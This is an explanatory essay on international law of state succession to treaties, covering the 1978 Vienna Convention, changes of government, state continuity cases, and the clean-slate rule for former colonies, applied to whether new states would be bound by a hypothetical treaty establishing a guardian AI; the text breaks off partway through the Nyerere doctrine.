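# State succession to treaties, and whether future political communities would be bound by an agreement establishing a guardian AI

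## What state succession is, and why a guardian AI raises the question

State succession occurs when one state takes over responsibility for a territory's international relations from another. This happens when a colony becomes independent, a province secedes, a federation dissolves, two countries merge, or one country transfers territory to another. International law, some of it written and much of it disputed, governs what happens to the old state's treaties that applied to the territory before the change.

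Suppose 150 states conclude a treaty that establishes a guardian AI. Eighty years later, a province of one of them becomes an independent state, peacefully and with the parent state's agreement. The new state's government never signed the treaty, and almost nobody living there was an adult when the parent state signed it. Does the treaty bind the new state?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, meant to protect humanity from catastrophes, including those that rival AI systems might cause. The guardian agreement is the global treaty that would establish such a system and oblige states to accept it. No such agreement exists, so any claim about how the law would treat it is an inference from rules that states made with other treaties in mind.

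Succession would matter more to this agreement than to most. Its drafters would presumably want the protection to last for generations, and states often do not last that long. *State Succession in Treaties* (Zimmermann and Devaney, 2019), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, lists among the recent cases the unifications of Germany and Yemen and the dissolutions of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all within about three years. South Sudan followed in 2011. The protection would also have a gap if a new state could start outside the agreement, because its territory might become a lawful place to build the kind of system the guardian AI was meant to prevent.

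### States, governments and consent

A state is a legal person with a territory, a population, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The government is whoever acts for the state at a given time. Treaties bind the state, so they survive the fall of the government that signed them. Zimmermann and Devaney therefore exclude revolutions, coups, military occupation and the collapse of effective government from state succession, because the territory does not pass to a different state in any of these cases. Removing the leaders who accepted a guardian agreement, whether by election or by coup, would not by itself end the agreement for their country.

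Most of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) ("the 1978 Convention"), the main attempt to write the rules down. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A party is a state that has accepted a treaty and to which that treaty currently applies. A bilateral treaty has two parties, and a multilateral treaty has more. Multilateral treaties usually have a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the text and receives notices about it.

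Treaties bind states because states agree to them. A state must carry out in good faith what it has accepted, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The preamble of the 1978 Convention lists this rule and free consent among the principles that states universally recognize. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 ("the 1969 Convention"), which contains the general rules on making, applying and ending treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent.

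On this basis the province looks like an outsider, because it did not exist when the treaty was made and so cannot have agreed to it. The other parties will see it differently. They struck a bargain that covered the province's territory, have kept their side for eighty years, and may now lose part of what they bargained for through no act of their own. Two opposed doctrines grew up around this conflict and, according to Zimmermann and Devaney, long dominated the field. Universal succession passes the old state's treaties to the new one, which favours the other parties. The *tabula rasa*, or clean-slate, approach lets the new state begin free of those treaties, in line with a strict idea of sovereignty. In Zimmermann and Devaney's view, neither doctrine gives workable answers across the full range of cases, and customary law has been moving towards more differentiated answers.

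The parent state and the province could not settle the matter between themselves either. When the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, it agreed with the United Kingdom, by an exchange of letters, to assume all British obligations under treaties that applied to Malaya and to enjoy the matching rights. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law, used this exchange as its typical example of such a deal in the commentary that the United Nations (1979) published with the records of the conference on the 1978 Convention. The Commission concluded that such a deal binds only the two states that make it. International law has no general way for a party to assign its treaty rights or duties without the other parties' consent.

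Article 8 of the 1978 Convention adopts that conclusion. Article 9 applies the same reasoning to a new state that acts alone. Its declaration that the old treaties will continue does not by itself make the old state's obligations and rights those of the new state or of the other parties. A *notification of succession*, a written notice by which a successor state consents to be considered bound by a particular multilateral treaty, is narrower and more effective. Zimmermann and Devaney report that depositaries look for a declaration that names specific treaties and do not treat a general statement about all of them as enough.

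### Predecessors, successors and the ways a state can change

In the province's case, the parent is the *predecessor state*, the province is the *successor state*, and the day the province takes over its own foreign relations is the *date of the succession*. A predecessor state need not disappear, and here the parent continues to exist with less land.

In the United Nations records, the International Law Commission explains that "succession" means only that one state has replaced another, "leaving aside any connotation of inheritance of rights or obligations". Describing the province as a successor state therefore does not settle any question about its treaties without a further rule. The Commission preferred "responsibility for the international relations of territory" to "sovereignty" because the phrase also fits protectorates, mandates and other territories whose status was unusual. "Responsibility"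 here does not refer to liability for wrongful acts.

States come into being, disappear and change shape in five main ways.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decolonization | A dependent territory becomes a state, and the colonial power continues | Malaya, from the United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Separation | Part of a state becomes a new state, and the old one continues | South Sudan, from Sudan, 2011 |
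| Dissolution | A state ceases to exist and two or more new states replace it | Czechoslovakia, 1993 |
| Union | Two states become one | North and South Yemen, 1990 |
| Transfer of territory | Land passes from one existing state to another | Hong Kong, from the United Kingdom to China, 1997 |

The classification matters because the 1978 Convention applies different rules to different kinds of change. A former colony starts with a clean slate, whereas a state formed by separation or dissolution automatically keeps its predecessor's treaties, subject to exceptions. Two territories covered by the same treaties could therefore become independent on the same day with different obligations.

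Much can therefore depend on whether a territory was "dependent" just before it became a state. Article 2 reserves the term *newly independent state* for successors whose territory was dependent. The Commission considered colonies, trusteeships, mandates and protectorates and found no reason to distinguish between them for this purpose. It deliberately excluded states formed when part of an existing state breaks away, and chose the longer term over "new state" to make that exclusion clear. Zimmermann and Devaney think the category has lost its relevance now that decolonization has ended. If they are right, a province that left its parent state eighty years into a guardian agreement would most likely count as a separation, though its lawyers might still have reason to argue that it had effectively been a colony.

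### The 1978 Convention and its limited authority

The International Law Commission finished its draft articles in 1974, and a UN conference in Vienna debated them in 1977 and 1978. Delegates adopted the text in August 1978 with 82 votes in favour and two abstentions, from France and Switzerland, according to the American Society of International Law's note to its printing of the UN text.

Ratification went far more slowly than the vote would suggest. The Convention needed fifteen states to bring it into force, which took eighteen years, and it took effect on 6 November 1996. Of the fifteen listed in the United Nations Treaty Series, seven had emerged, or in Estonia's case re-emerged, from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia only a few years before. The list also includes Yugoslavia's own ratification of 1980. That federation had since broken apart, and four of its successors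 are on the list too.

The Convention now has 23 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de traités*, the French version of the UN's official status page. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed the same 23 in August 2026. The latest is Brazil, which ratified in 2019. Six former parts of Yugoslavia (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia) joined by notifying succession. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have not even signed.

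Zimmermann and Devaney say a main reason for the low number is that the text favours the interests of former dependent territories. This better explains why the old colonial powers did not join than why most former colonies did not. Many former colonies had been independent for a decade or more by 1978 and had presumably already dealt with their inherited treaties. The Convention would not have applied to their independence in any case.

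The Convention would not have applied because Article 7 confines it to successions that occur after its entry into force, unless the states concerned agree otherwise. It entered into force in November 1996, so the article excludes nearly all of decolonization, German and Yemeni unification, and the break-ups of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. The Commission approved the article by 8 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions, and some members warned that it might make the whole draft look irrelevant to the current interests of many states. The eighteen-year wait for ratifications supported their warning, probably more than they expected.

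States can agree to apply the Convention to successions that took place before the cut-off, but only in relation to other states that accept this. When Slovakia ratified in 1995, it declared that it would apply the Convention to its own emergence from Czechoslovakia in relation to any state that accepted the declaration. The Czech Republic accepted it and made a matching declaration when it ratified in 1999, according to Overheid.nl.

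A deeper difficulty with successions after 1996 is that a new state cannot have joined the 1978 Convention before it existed, so the Convention has to reach states that never consented to it. The Commission noticed part of this problem. It measured Article 7's cut-off from the date on which the Convention came into force generally, because using the date for each individual state would have excluded every successor from the start. The arrangement worked for Montenegro, which notified its succession in October 2006 and has been bound by the Convention since its independence on 3 June 2006. But Montenegro chose to send that notice. Had it stayed silent, another state could have argued that Montenegro had inherited the Convention from its predecessor, but that argument would have been circular. The province in the guardian AI example would be in the same position. As a treaty, the Convention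 would clearly govern its case only if the province joined.

Article 6 further limits the Convention to successions that conform to international law, and in particular to the principles of the UN Charter. Some members of the Commission thought the article unnecessary, since codifiers ordinarily assume they are writing for lawful situations. Others wanted the point made expressly, above all for transfers of territory. One government suggested denying unlawful successors the benefits of the rules while holding them to the obligations, but the Commission kept its simpler text. The suggestion might have been useful for a guardian agreement. A breakaway regime created by a foreign invasion would fall outside the Convention altogether, and it could well be the one the other parties most wanted to hold to the old commitments. They would have to rely on other law, perhaps by refusing to recognize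 the regime as a state and treating the territory as still part of the parent state.

The 1978 Convention covers few cases, and customary international law governs the rest. Customary rules bind states without a treaty because they reflect general practice that states accept as law. Article 7 of the Convention expressly leaves those rules in place. An article that also reflects custom can therefore apply to the Soviet and Yugoslav successions, and to the United States and China, even though the Convention does not apply to any of them as a treaty. An article that does not reflect custom can bind at most 23 states.

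The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Succession of States in respect of Treaties with commentaries* (1974) combine existing law with proposals for new law, and the Commission thought it impracticable to assign each provision to one or the other. Zimmermann and Devaney, drawing on more than forty additional years of practice, find that states have mostly improvised case by case and that very few rules have undoubtedly become customary law. They are confident about the rules on boundaries and on treaties attached to a particular piece of land, and about the rule that transferred territory leaves the old state's treaties and comes under the new state's. They are much less sure that a state which separates from a surviving parent automatically keeps the parent's treaties, and the province's case would most probably depend on that rule.

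## When a revolution or a loss of territory leaves the state the same

Before applying any rule on succession, a lawyer has to establish that a new state exists. A state that remains the same legal person through a revolution or a loss of territory is called a *continuing state*, and its treaties still bind it. The UN Secretariat made this distinction in 1947, when Pakistan separated from India. India kept its treaties and its UN membership, while Pakistan counted as a new state and had to apply to join. Like India, the province's parent state would most likely remain bound by its treaties, including the guardian agreement, but the agreement would cover less territory.

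### Changes of government and the Tinoco arbitration

The best-known ruling on changes of government arose from a coup in Costa Rica. In January 1917 Frederico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew the president. He won an election by some 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the 1871 constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe as opposition grew. The next government restored the old constitution, and its Congress annulled the contracts that Tinoco's executive had made with private persons. Two companies under British protection stood to lose. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in Tinoco-era banknotes, and an oil company held a concession covering about half the country.

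Britain and Costa Rica sent the dispute to William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator. In his award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), Taft adopted a principle from the American jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired".

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's acts were void because he had taken power in breach of the 1871 constitution. Taft answered that on this view no revolution could produce a new government, since a revolution sets the existing constitution aside. His test was control, meaning whether people in the country accepted Tinoco's authority and whether any rival government operated there. Tinoco had governed peacefully for two years, and Taft thought that was enough. Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never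 recognized Tinoco. Twenty governments had recognized him, but the United States had refused because of the way he came to power, and Britain, France and Italy had probably followed its lead. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control, so he considered a refusal based on a regime's illegitimate origins weak evidence that it lacked control.

Taft accepted Britain's argument about continuity but denied it most of the money. He found that the bank had paid out $200,000 knowing that Tinoco and his brother would use it to support themselves abroad. He rejected the bank's claim, but awarded it a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained over the brother's property. The oil concession failed because only one chamber had approved its tax exemptions, and Tinoco's own constitution required the approval of the full Congress. A later government is therefore bound by an earlier one's commitments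 only if they would have bound the earlier government.

The dispute concerned a bank claim and an oil contract, so Taft did not have to rule on treaties, but his remarks about them support the same conclusion. He quoted the scholar Edwin Borchard's view that treaties made by a government in actual control are generally valid obligations of the state. He also observed that an international tribunal will still give effect to a treaty that a country has repealed by statute. If the same reasoning applied to a guardian agreement, a dictator in firm control of a country could bind the country to it, and a later democratic parliament could not release the country just by annulling his acts.

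### The Soviet claim that a revolution ends old commitments

The Soviet government had rejected this reasoning before Taft's award. Its decree repudiating the debts of both the tsar and the provisional government was dated 3 February 1918, according to MR Online. Toussaint (2018), who sympathizes with the repudiation, writes that the governments of the great powers unanimously condemned it.

The two sides met in April 1922 at a conference in Genoa on rebuilding the European economy. Experts from the inviting powers had prepared a draft, printed in the *1922 Genoa Conference papers* (1922), with a chapter on the "liquidation of past obligations". Under its first article, the Soviet government "shall accept the financial obligations of its predecessors" (quoted in Toussaint, *In 1922 creditor powers again attempt to subjugate the Soviets*, 2017).

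The Soviet delegation replied that revolutions break violently with the past and create new legal standards in a country's foreign relations as well as at home, so the governments they produce need not respect the obligations of those they overthrow. The American ambassador in Italy sent Washington an English translation of the reply in *The Ambassador in Italy (Child) to the Secretary of State*. The delegation's main precedent was revolutionary France, which declared in 1792 that "the sovereignty of peoples is not bound by the treaties of tyrants" and later paid only a third of its national debt. Not all of France's treaty partners had agreed. Thomas Jefferson, then American secretary of state, argued in 1793 that the treaties with the fallen French king still stood. The delegation also cited the United States, which it said had repudiated the treaties of England and Spain. That example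 fits badly because the American colonies had become a new state, whereas Russia had changed its regime.

The Soviet argument is most persuasive where people had no say in what their rulers promised, as under the tsar. But it would let a country escape any treaty by overturning its own social order. Treaty partners would then have reason to fear one another's revolutions, and perhaps to help suppress them.

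The delegation was also willing to bargain over the principle. *Mémorandum et débat au Comité des experts de la Conférence de Gênes* (Rakovsky, 1922) records that in April the delegation had offered to pay imperial debts contracted before 1 August 1914 in return for immediate financial aid and full legal recognition. In the reply that Child forwarded, it denied any legal duty to pay but repeated that it would assume the old governments' obligations in exchange for credits and other concessions. It excluded the war debts on the ground that Russia had left the war and had no share in its advantages. The powers did not offer the credits it wanted. International Viewpoint's *Genoa 1922 proposals and counter proposals on the Tsarist debt* dates the reply to 11 May and treats it as the end of the negotiations.

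The Soviet theory did not become law, and revolutions still fall outside state succession. A government that came to power promising to free its country from a guardian AI might well revive the theory, but the argument would probably fail. The government would need another way to leave the agreement, such as an exit clause.

### Russia, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states

Loss of territory is a harder case, because there is no agreed point at which a state has lost too much to remain the same state. *Room for ‘State continuity’ in international law?* (Ziemele, 2015) sets out a test proposed by James Crawford, who wrote *The Creation of States*. Under this test, a state continues as long as an identifiable political community exists over a significant part of the original territory and people. "Significant" leaves plenty of room for disagreement, as three claims from the early 1990s show.

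| Claimant | Territory and people | What it claimed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1991 | About three-quarters of Soviet land and just over half the population | To continue the Soviet Union's legal position | Accepted |
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, 1992 | Less than half of the old federation's land and population | To be the same state as socialist Yugoslavia | Rejected; joined the UN as a new member in 2000 |
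| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 1991 | Their own countries, under Soviet rule for about fifty years | To be the same states that the Soviet Union had occupied in 1940 | Widely accepted |

Russia was the largest former Soviet republic, and other states supported its claim to continue the Soviet Union. On 24 December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. The Commonwealth of Independent States, which most of the former Soviet republics had just formed, backed him. Soviet embassies became Russian embassies. No other republic claimed to be the Soviet Union, and foreign governments had practical reasons to want a single state answerable for Soviet commitments, including those on nuclear weapons.

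The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics that remained after the other four had left. Those four opposed its claim to be the same state as the old Yugoslavia. The Badinter Commission, which advised the European Community on the break-up, concluded that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist. In September 1992 the Security Council and the General Assembly refused to let the new federation automatically take over the old Yugoslavia's seat at the United Nations.

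Size alone cannot explain why other states refused to accept Serbia as the continuing state of Yugoslavia. Pakistan lost more than half of its people when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, yet no one challenged its claim to be the same state. Ziemele puts more weight on Serbia's conduct. Being accepted as the continuing state would have given Serbia a "legal and moral advantage", which other states withheld because of the grave humanitarian situation Serbia had created.

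The three Baltic states argued that the Soviet occupation of 1940 was unlawful and could not extinguish them, so they were recovering their independence rather than seceding from the Soviet Union. Their claim depended on that illegality, because if control alone had decided the matter, as it did for Tinoco's government, five decades of Soviet administration would have counted heavily against them. Ziemele, a Latvian jurist and former doctoral student of Crawford's, supports the claim. She stresses the sense of identity that survived Soviet rule and the return to pre-occupation constitutions and institutions. *Acceptance of a Claim for State Continuity* (2016), an article on Latvia's case, makes the related argument that international lawyers should pay attention to a state's internal constitutional processes when they have consequences abroad.

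The legal result was different from Russia's. In principle, a Baltic state that had existed all along kept its own treaties from before 1940 and had no reason to inherit the Soviet Union's. The same logic could help or hurt the other parties to a guardian agreement. A country that joined the agreement and was later annexed unlawfully would presumably still be a party when it regained independence. A country unlawfully annexed before the agreement existed could regain independence without being bound by it, even if the occupying power had accepted the guardian AI for all the territory under its control.

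### Craven's argument about identity

Craven (1998) argues in *The Problem of State Succession and the Identity of States* that such disputes are hard to settle because lawyers derive the consequences of a change from how they classify it, and the facts often fit more than one classification. The break-up of Yugoslavia could be read as four republics seceding from a state that survived, or as the whole state dissolving. The two readings lead to opposite answers about who keeps the old state's rights and obligations.

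Craven finds the official answer on Yugoslavia unconvincing as it stands. The new federation never lost all of its territory, population, government or independence, and no state withdrew recognition from it. If those are the conditions for being a state, Yugoslavia never stopped meeting them. Craven therefore separates two questions that lawyers had treated as one. The standard criteria for statehood cover features that all states share, so they can show whether an entity is a state but not whether it is the *same* state as an earlier one, which depends on what distinguishes that state from others.

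An earlier scholar, D. P. O'Connell, thought the law of succession should hardly depend on whether the state remained the same. He saw little practical difference between a change of government and a change of sovereignty. In both cases he would have presumed that treaties continued, with exceptions depending on the extent of political, economic and social disruption. This approach would appeal to anyone who wants a guardian agreement to last, since nobody could escape it just by showing that the state was a new one.

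Craven has two main objections. The first is that whether a state is still the same state matters for some purposes, such as deciding who holds a seat in an international organization or who is responsible for the old state's wrongs. The second is that O'Connell's presumption gives too little weight to consent, which remains the ordinary basis of treaty obligations. Craven thinks the presumption appeals only to those who value legal continuity above a new state's freedom to determine its own legal future.

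Craven proposes treating identity as a matter of degree. Lawyers would examine how far the social, cultural and political community had remained the same, what kind of obligation it was and how it arose. Obligations that helped to define the community would be presumed to survive. Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, might be a reason to refuse obligations that colonial or undemocratic regimes had taken on. This would revive a limited version of the Soviet argument. Craven leaves the details for later work, so it is unclear how a court would measure degrees of identity or who would make the final decision.

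Craven credits O'Connell with seeing that the traditional approach left a great deal to "political technique or argument". This suggests a stronger claim, which Craven does not quite make, that states decide whether a state is still the same one partly based on the legal consequences they want.

Yugoslavia provides the best evidence for that claim. The UN's political bodies had refused to treat the new federation as the old one when it claimed the old one's seat. Yet in 1996, in a case brought by Bosnia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, treated the federation as a party to the Genocide Convention because it had declared in April 1992 that it would remain bound. Because that declaration rested, as Craven points out, on the federation's claim to be the same state, the court was in effect treating it as the old one. In the same year a UN guide for depositaries described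 the federation as the predecessor state, with its treaty obligations unaffected, but the UN issued a correction after the United States, Germany and Guinea objected.

Crawford's approach makes this look less arbitrary. According to Ziemele, he holds that whether a state is the same can be asked only in relation to a specific legal question, so the answer could differ for a UN seat and for a treaty. Still, the results probably played some part.

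The other two cases support the stronger claim less clearly. Accepting Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union was convenient for almost everyone, but Russia would have passed Crawford's test anyway. Accepting the Baltic claim denied the Soviet Union the legal benefit of an unlawful occupation. Many governments wanted that result, but it also followed from a legal principle against acquiring territory by force. The facts seem to have limited who could plausibly claim to be the old state. Nobody would have accepted Moldova as the Soviet Union, for example. Where the facts left room for doubt, the reaction of other states mattered most.

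The parties to a guardian agreement would have a strong interest in treating a shrunken or transformed state as the same state, because it would then stay bound without new consent. They could not rely much on these precedents if the state itself disagreed, because Russia, the Yugoslav federation and the Baltic states all wanted to be the old state. Soviet Russia in 1922 is the nearest example here of a government resisting its predecessor's commitments, and even its delegation argued from the effects of revolution and did not claim that Russia was a new country.

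### States that lose their land to the sea

In all of these cases, someone still controlled some territory. Rising seas could leave a low-lying island state with no territory at all. Craven argued in 1998 that if the sea submerged a state's territory, or its whole population left, it should be possible to conclude that the state had ceased to exist. He reasoned that the conditions for becoming a state should logically also determine when it ends. But he noted that states rarely withdraw recognition once they have given it, especially where no successor exists to take over the legal relations. States continued to recognize Somalia when its government collapsed.

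In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice stated that once a state is established, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements does not necessarily end its statehood. This wording favours continued statehood without guaranteeing it. The opinion is not binding in the way a judgment is, and it did not settle how long a state without land could last. The International Law Commission's study group on sea-level rise has also considered a presumption that statehood continues in these circumstances.

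If the state survives, its treaties should remain in force. After losing its land, an island state that had joined a guardian agreement would presumably still be a party and keep any vote the agreement gave it. Duties tied to its territory, such as inspecting data centres there, would have nothing left to apply to.

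## The clean-slate rule for former colonies

A state that remains the same legal person keeps its treaties automatically. A former colony is a new state, and under Article 16 of the 1978 Convention it does not have to keep a treaty in force or join it merely because the colonial power had applied it to the territory before independence.

The article removes only that one ground of obligation. Customary rules bind the new state even where an old treaty repeats them, some treaties attach to the territory itself, and the new state can still choose to be bound. The rule also covers only former dependencies. Under Article 34, a state formed by separation is presumed to be bound by its predecessor's treaties.

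The International Law Commission's commentary distinguishes a duty to keep the old treaties from a right to keep them. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification has a right but no duty to join it, and the Commission saw a former colony's position in much the same way. It therefore found the "clean slate" metaphor misleading, since the phrase suggests that independence wipes out the old treaties, when in practice new states often continued or renewed them.

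### Joining a multilateral treaty by notice

Article 17 gives a newly independent state the right to become a party to any multilateral treaty that was in force for its territory at the date of the succession. The state does this by sending a notification of succession and, with a few exceptions, does not need the other parties' consent.

This followed the UN Secretary-General's existing practice as a depositary. Whenever a dependent territory became independent, he wrote to its government to ask whether it considered itself bound by the treaties that had applied there. He neither consulted the existing parties before writing nor waited for their reactions when the new state accepted. The Commission knew of no party that had ever objected.

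A former colony's right to join a treaty comes from the treaty's earlier link to its territory, so the treaty needs no clause admitting new members. The link must exist in international law, whether or not the treaty was part of the colony's domestic law. Where a treaty had no clause on territorial scope, as with the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the UN Secretary-General assumed that the colonial power had accepted it for all its dependencies. When African governments asked about certain League of Nations opium treaties, he told them they could not join because those treaties covered only Far Eastern territories.

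Article 22 requires the notice to be in writing and sent to the depositary. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign it without further proof of authority, but any other official may have to produce a document authorizing them to act. The notice takes effect when the depositary receives it. The Convention sets no deadline for sending one.

Article 23 then backdates the new state's membership but suspends the treaty's operation between it and the other parties until it gives notice. Suppose a colony becomes independent on 1 January 2030 and its notice reaches the depositary on 1 July 2033. It counts as a party from independence, but unless the states have agreed otherwise, it owed the others nothing under the treaty for those three and a half years. Under a guardian agreement, the suspension would matter far more than the backdated membership, because the new state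 could spend those years building AI systems that the agreement prohibited.

A state that joins in this way becomes a separate party and does not simply take over the colonial power's position. Unless it indicates otherwise, it keeps the colonial power's reservations, which are statements that exclude or modify particular provisions. It can usually add its own reservations.

Article 17(2) removes this right where the new state's participation would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose or would radically change the conditions for its operation. Malawi met this kind of obstacle in 1968, when it asked about its position under the European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain had ratified. The Council of Europe's Secretary-General pointed out that the convention was tied to membership of the Council. Malawi replied that any connection it had inherited through Britain should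 be regarded as over.

Article 17(3) lets a new state join a treaty meant for a closed group only if all the parties consent. The treaty's terms may show that it is meant for such a group, as may the small number of negotiating states taken together with the treaty's purpose. Sweden's delegate warned in the General Assembly's legal committee that these exceptions depended on circumstances that were hard to determine and could lead to disputes. The record of that debate, the United Nations' *1489th meeting* (1974), also contains his complaint that the draft never defined a "dependent territory", which left states with no legal test for distinguishing one from an ordinary part of a state.

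A guardian agreement with 150 parties would be hard to describe as a treaty for a closed group. If one of those parties held an overseas dependency that later became independent, the new state could probably join by notice, whether or not the other parties agreed. If the agreement also created an international organization, the new state would have to follow its membership rules too, just as Pakistan had to apply to join the UN.

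### Bilateral treaties and provisional application

Under Article 24, a bilateral treaty stays in force between the new state and the other party only if both agree, either expressly or through conduct that amounts to agreement. The treaty then normally applies from the date of the succession.

Argentina, for example, at first reasoned that Pakistan, as a new state, had no part in the Anglo-Argentine extradition treaty of 1889, but later agreed to treat it as in force between them. Such an arrangement is separate from the original treaty. Had the Convention applied, then under Articles 25 and 26, if Britain and Argentina had later ended or amended their treaty, that alone would not have changed the one between Argentina and Pakistan. Nor would the treaty have come into force between Pakistan and Britain. Any bilateral side agreements to a guardian agreement, for instance on inspecting data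 centres, would likewise need the consent of both governments after independence.

A new state may need some treaties to keep operating before it has reviewed them all. Articles 27 and 28 let it apply them provisionally. For a multilateral treaty, the new state gives notice that it wants provisional application, and the treaty then applies between it and each party that agrees, expressly or by conduct. If the treaty is limited to a closed group, every party must consent. A bilateral treaty applies provisionally if both states agree, expressly or by conduct.

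Under Article 29, either side can end the arrangement on twelve months' notice, counted from the day the other side receives it, unless the treaty allows a shorter period or the states agree otherwise. A new state can also end provisional application of a multilateral treaty by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, and the article sets no waiting period in that case. A guardian agreement could therefore apply provisionally until a former colony decided whether to join, but only if the new state wanted this, and the provisional application could apparently end at short notice.

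### Why the Commission chose a clean slate

The Commission's commentary relies mostly on past practice. It cites the United States, the Spanish American republics, Belgium, Panama, Ireland, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Finland as new states that began with a clean slate. When Finland left Russia, for example, Britain held that a state formed from part of an old one did not succeed to the old state's treaties, apart from obligations such as those on river navigation.

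The Commission found the same pattern among modern depositaries. Switzerland, the depositary of the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims, did not list a new state as a party until the state had declared its position, even though the conventions were humanitarian and much of their content was general international law. Many new states declared that they were continuing their predecessors' participation, but almost as many joined afresh, without acknowledging any inherited duty.

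According to the commentary, twelve new states asked to be parties to the 1899 and 1907 Hague Conventions on the peaceful settlement of disputes because their predecessors had taken part. Three joined by accession, the ordinary way for an outsider to enter a treaty, and one declared that it was not bound. Numerous others had stated no position. The Commission concluded that new states had a right to take part but no duty to do so. The sixteen responses support that conclusion, but the silence of the rest is weaker evidence, since new foreign ministries may have had more urgent work.

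O'Connell (1979) raised a more serious challenge to the older precedents in *Reflections on the State Succession Convention*. He argued that the American and Spanish American cases were violent ruptures, unlike the slow and orderly process by which most modern colonies became independent. Most treaties in those days were political alliances, which war would have ended under any rule. Multilateral treaties were also scarce. He counted 45 general ones in 1919 and about a thousand by the late 1970s, of which he thought some 300 were essential to the working of international society. A country that started with no treaties therefore had much more to rebuild in 1979 than in 1919.

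O'Connell also found faults in individual examples. Norway's official treaty list still included several old Swedish-Russian treaties as applying between Norway and Finland, including rules on Sami grazing rights. This is hard to reconcile with Britain's simple statement about Finland. The advice on Pakistan in 1947 concerned membership of the UN, which depends on the organization's own constitution. These points weaken the claim that the clean slate was a long-settled rule, but the evidence from depositaries after 1945 remains.

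The Commission also made a separate argument from consent. A new state could reasonably ask why a treaty should bind it when the same treaty does not bind an older state that never joined. The Commission thought this argument applied even to widely accepted treaties that set general rules. Such a treaty may repeat customary law, which binds the new state anyway, but it may also contain purely contractual terms, such as a duty to submit disputes to a court. A duty to accept the authority of a particular AI system would resemble a contractual term much more than a customary rule, so the argument would apply strongly to a guardian agreement.

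Self-determination was the political foundation of the clean-slate rule. The Commission's 1972 report had a separate section on self-determination and treaty succession. In the 1974 debate Quentin-Baxter, New Zealand's delegate, recalled that most members had wanted the right of self-determination to be the key to the draft. If a people has that right, it makes little sense for the departing ruler to have settled the people's foreign commitments in advance.

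Quentin-Baxter added that lawyers in Oceania found this starting point hard to accept. New Zealand, his own country, had often relied on bilateral treaties that Britain had made long before the country became a state. New treaties take time to negotiate, and he did not want a new state to lose its place in international society on the day it became independent. One member of the Commission, Tammes, had suggested continuity at least for universal treaties that set general rules.

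### Devolution agreements

Colonial powers and new governments tried to prevent that loss through devolution agreements, such as Malaya's 1957 exchange of letters with Britain. Britain routinely proposed these agreements to its colonies. New Zealand made one with Western Samoa, the Netherlands with Indonesia, and Italy with Somalia. France made them with Laos, Vietnam and Morocco, but not usually with its African colonies.

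Britain wanted devolution agreements because some treaty obligations might continue to attach to a territory after independence, and it did not want other states to hold it responsible for them. Some members of the International Law Commission suspected that colonies had been required to sign in order to gain independence, and that this coercion might make the agreements invalid. Others replied that the later agreements mainly served to prevent a sudden gap in treaty relations. The Commission left the question of validity to the general law of treaties.

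Under Article 8, a devolution agreement has no effect of its own on the other parties to a treaty. Britain's view of these agreements depended on whether it was the former colonial power or the treaty partner. In 1961 it advised Nigeria that their devolution agreement was enough to make Nigeria a party to the Warsaw Convention of 1929 on air transport, and Nigeria eventually accepted this. But when Laos told Britain that an Anglo-French convention on civil procedure still applied between them because of a devolution agreement with France, Britain replied that it was happy to continue the convention, but only because the British and Laotian governments had both agreed to it.

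New states were selective too. Nigeria refused to accept that its devolution agreement bound it to Britain's obligations under certain extradition treaties. Indonesia held that its agreement with the Netherlands did not bind it to any individual treaty. The Secretary-General at first gave devolution agreements largely automatic effect, but later used them only as a reason to write to the new government for confirmation.

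The Commission still saw some value in these agreements as public statements of a new state's general willingness to continue the old treaties. If a party to a guardian agreement granted a dependency independence only if it promised to keep the agreement, that promise might bind the two of them. It would not by itself make the new state a party, and the other parties could not enforce it merely because they had an interest in it.

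### Tanganyika and the Nyerere doctrine

Tanganyika, the mainland part of what is now Tanzania, was the first state to try a different method. In March 1961 Britain suggested a devolution agreement. Tanganyika's government replied that, according to its legal advice, the agreement might let other states hold it to treaties from which independence would otherwise have released it, but would not let Tanganyika hold those states to the same treaties.

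Instead, Tanganyika's prime minister, Julius Nyerere, wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 9 December 1961, the day of independence, and asked him to circulate a declaration to all UN members. It proposed the following arrangement:

- Tanganyika would go on applying Britain's bilateral treaties for two years, until 8 December 1963, with any state that did the same in return.
- During those two years it hoped to negotiate with each state about keeping or changing each treaty.
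- When the period ended, it would regard the remaining treaties as terminated, except any that customary international law kept alive. That exception became important in the dispute over the Nile waters.
- It would review multilateral treaties one at a time, with no fixed deadline, and tell each depositary what it had decided. Until then, other parties could rely on those treaties against Tanganyika if they applied them in return.

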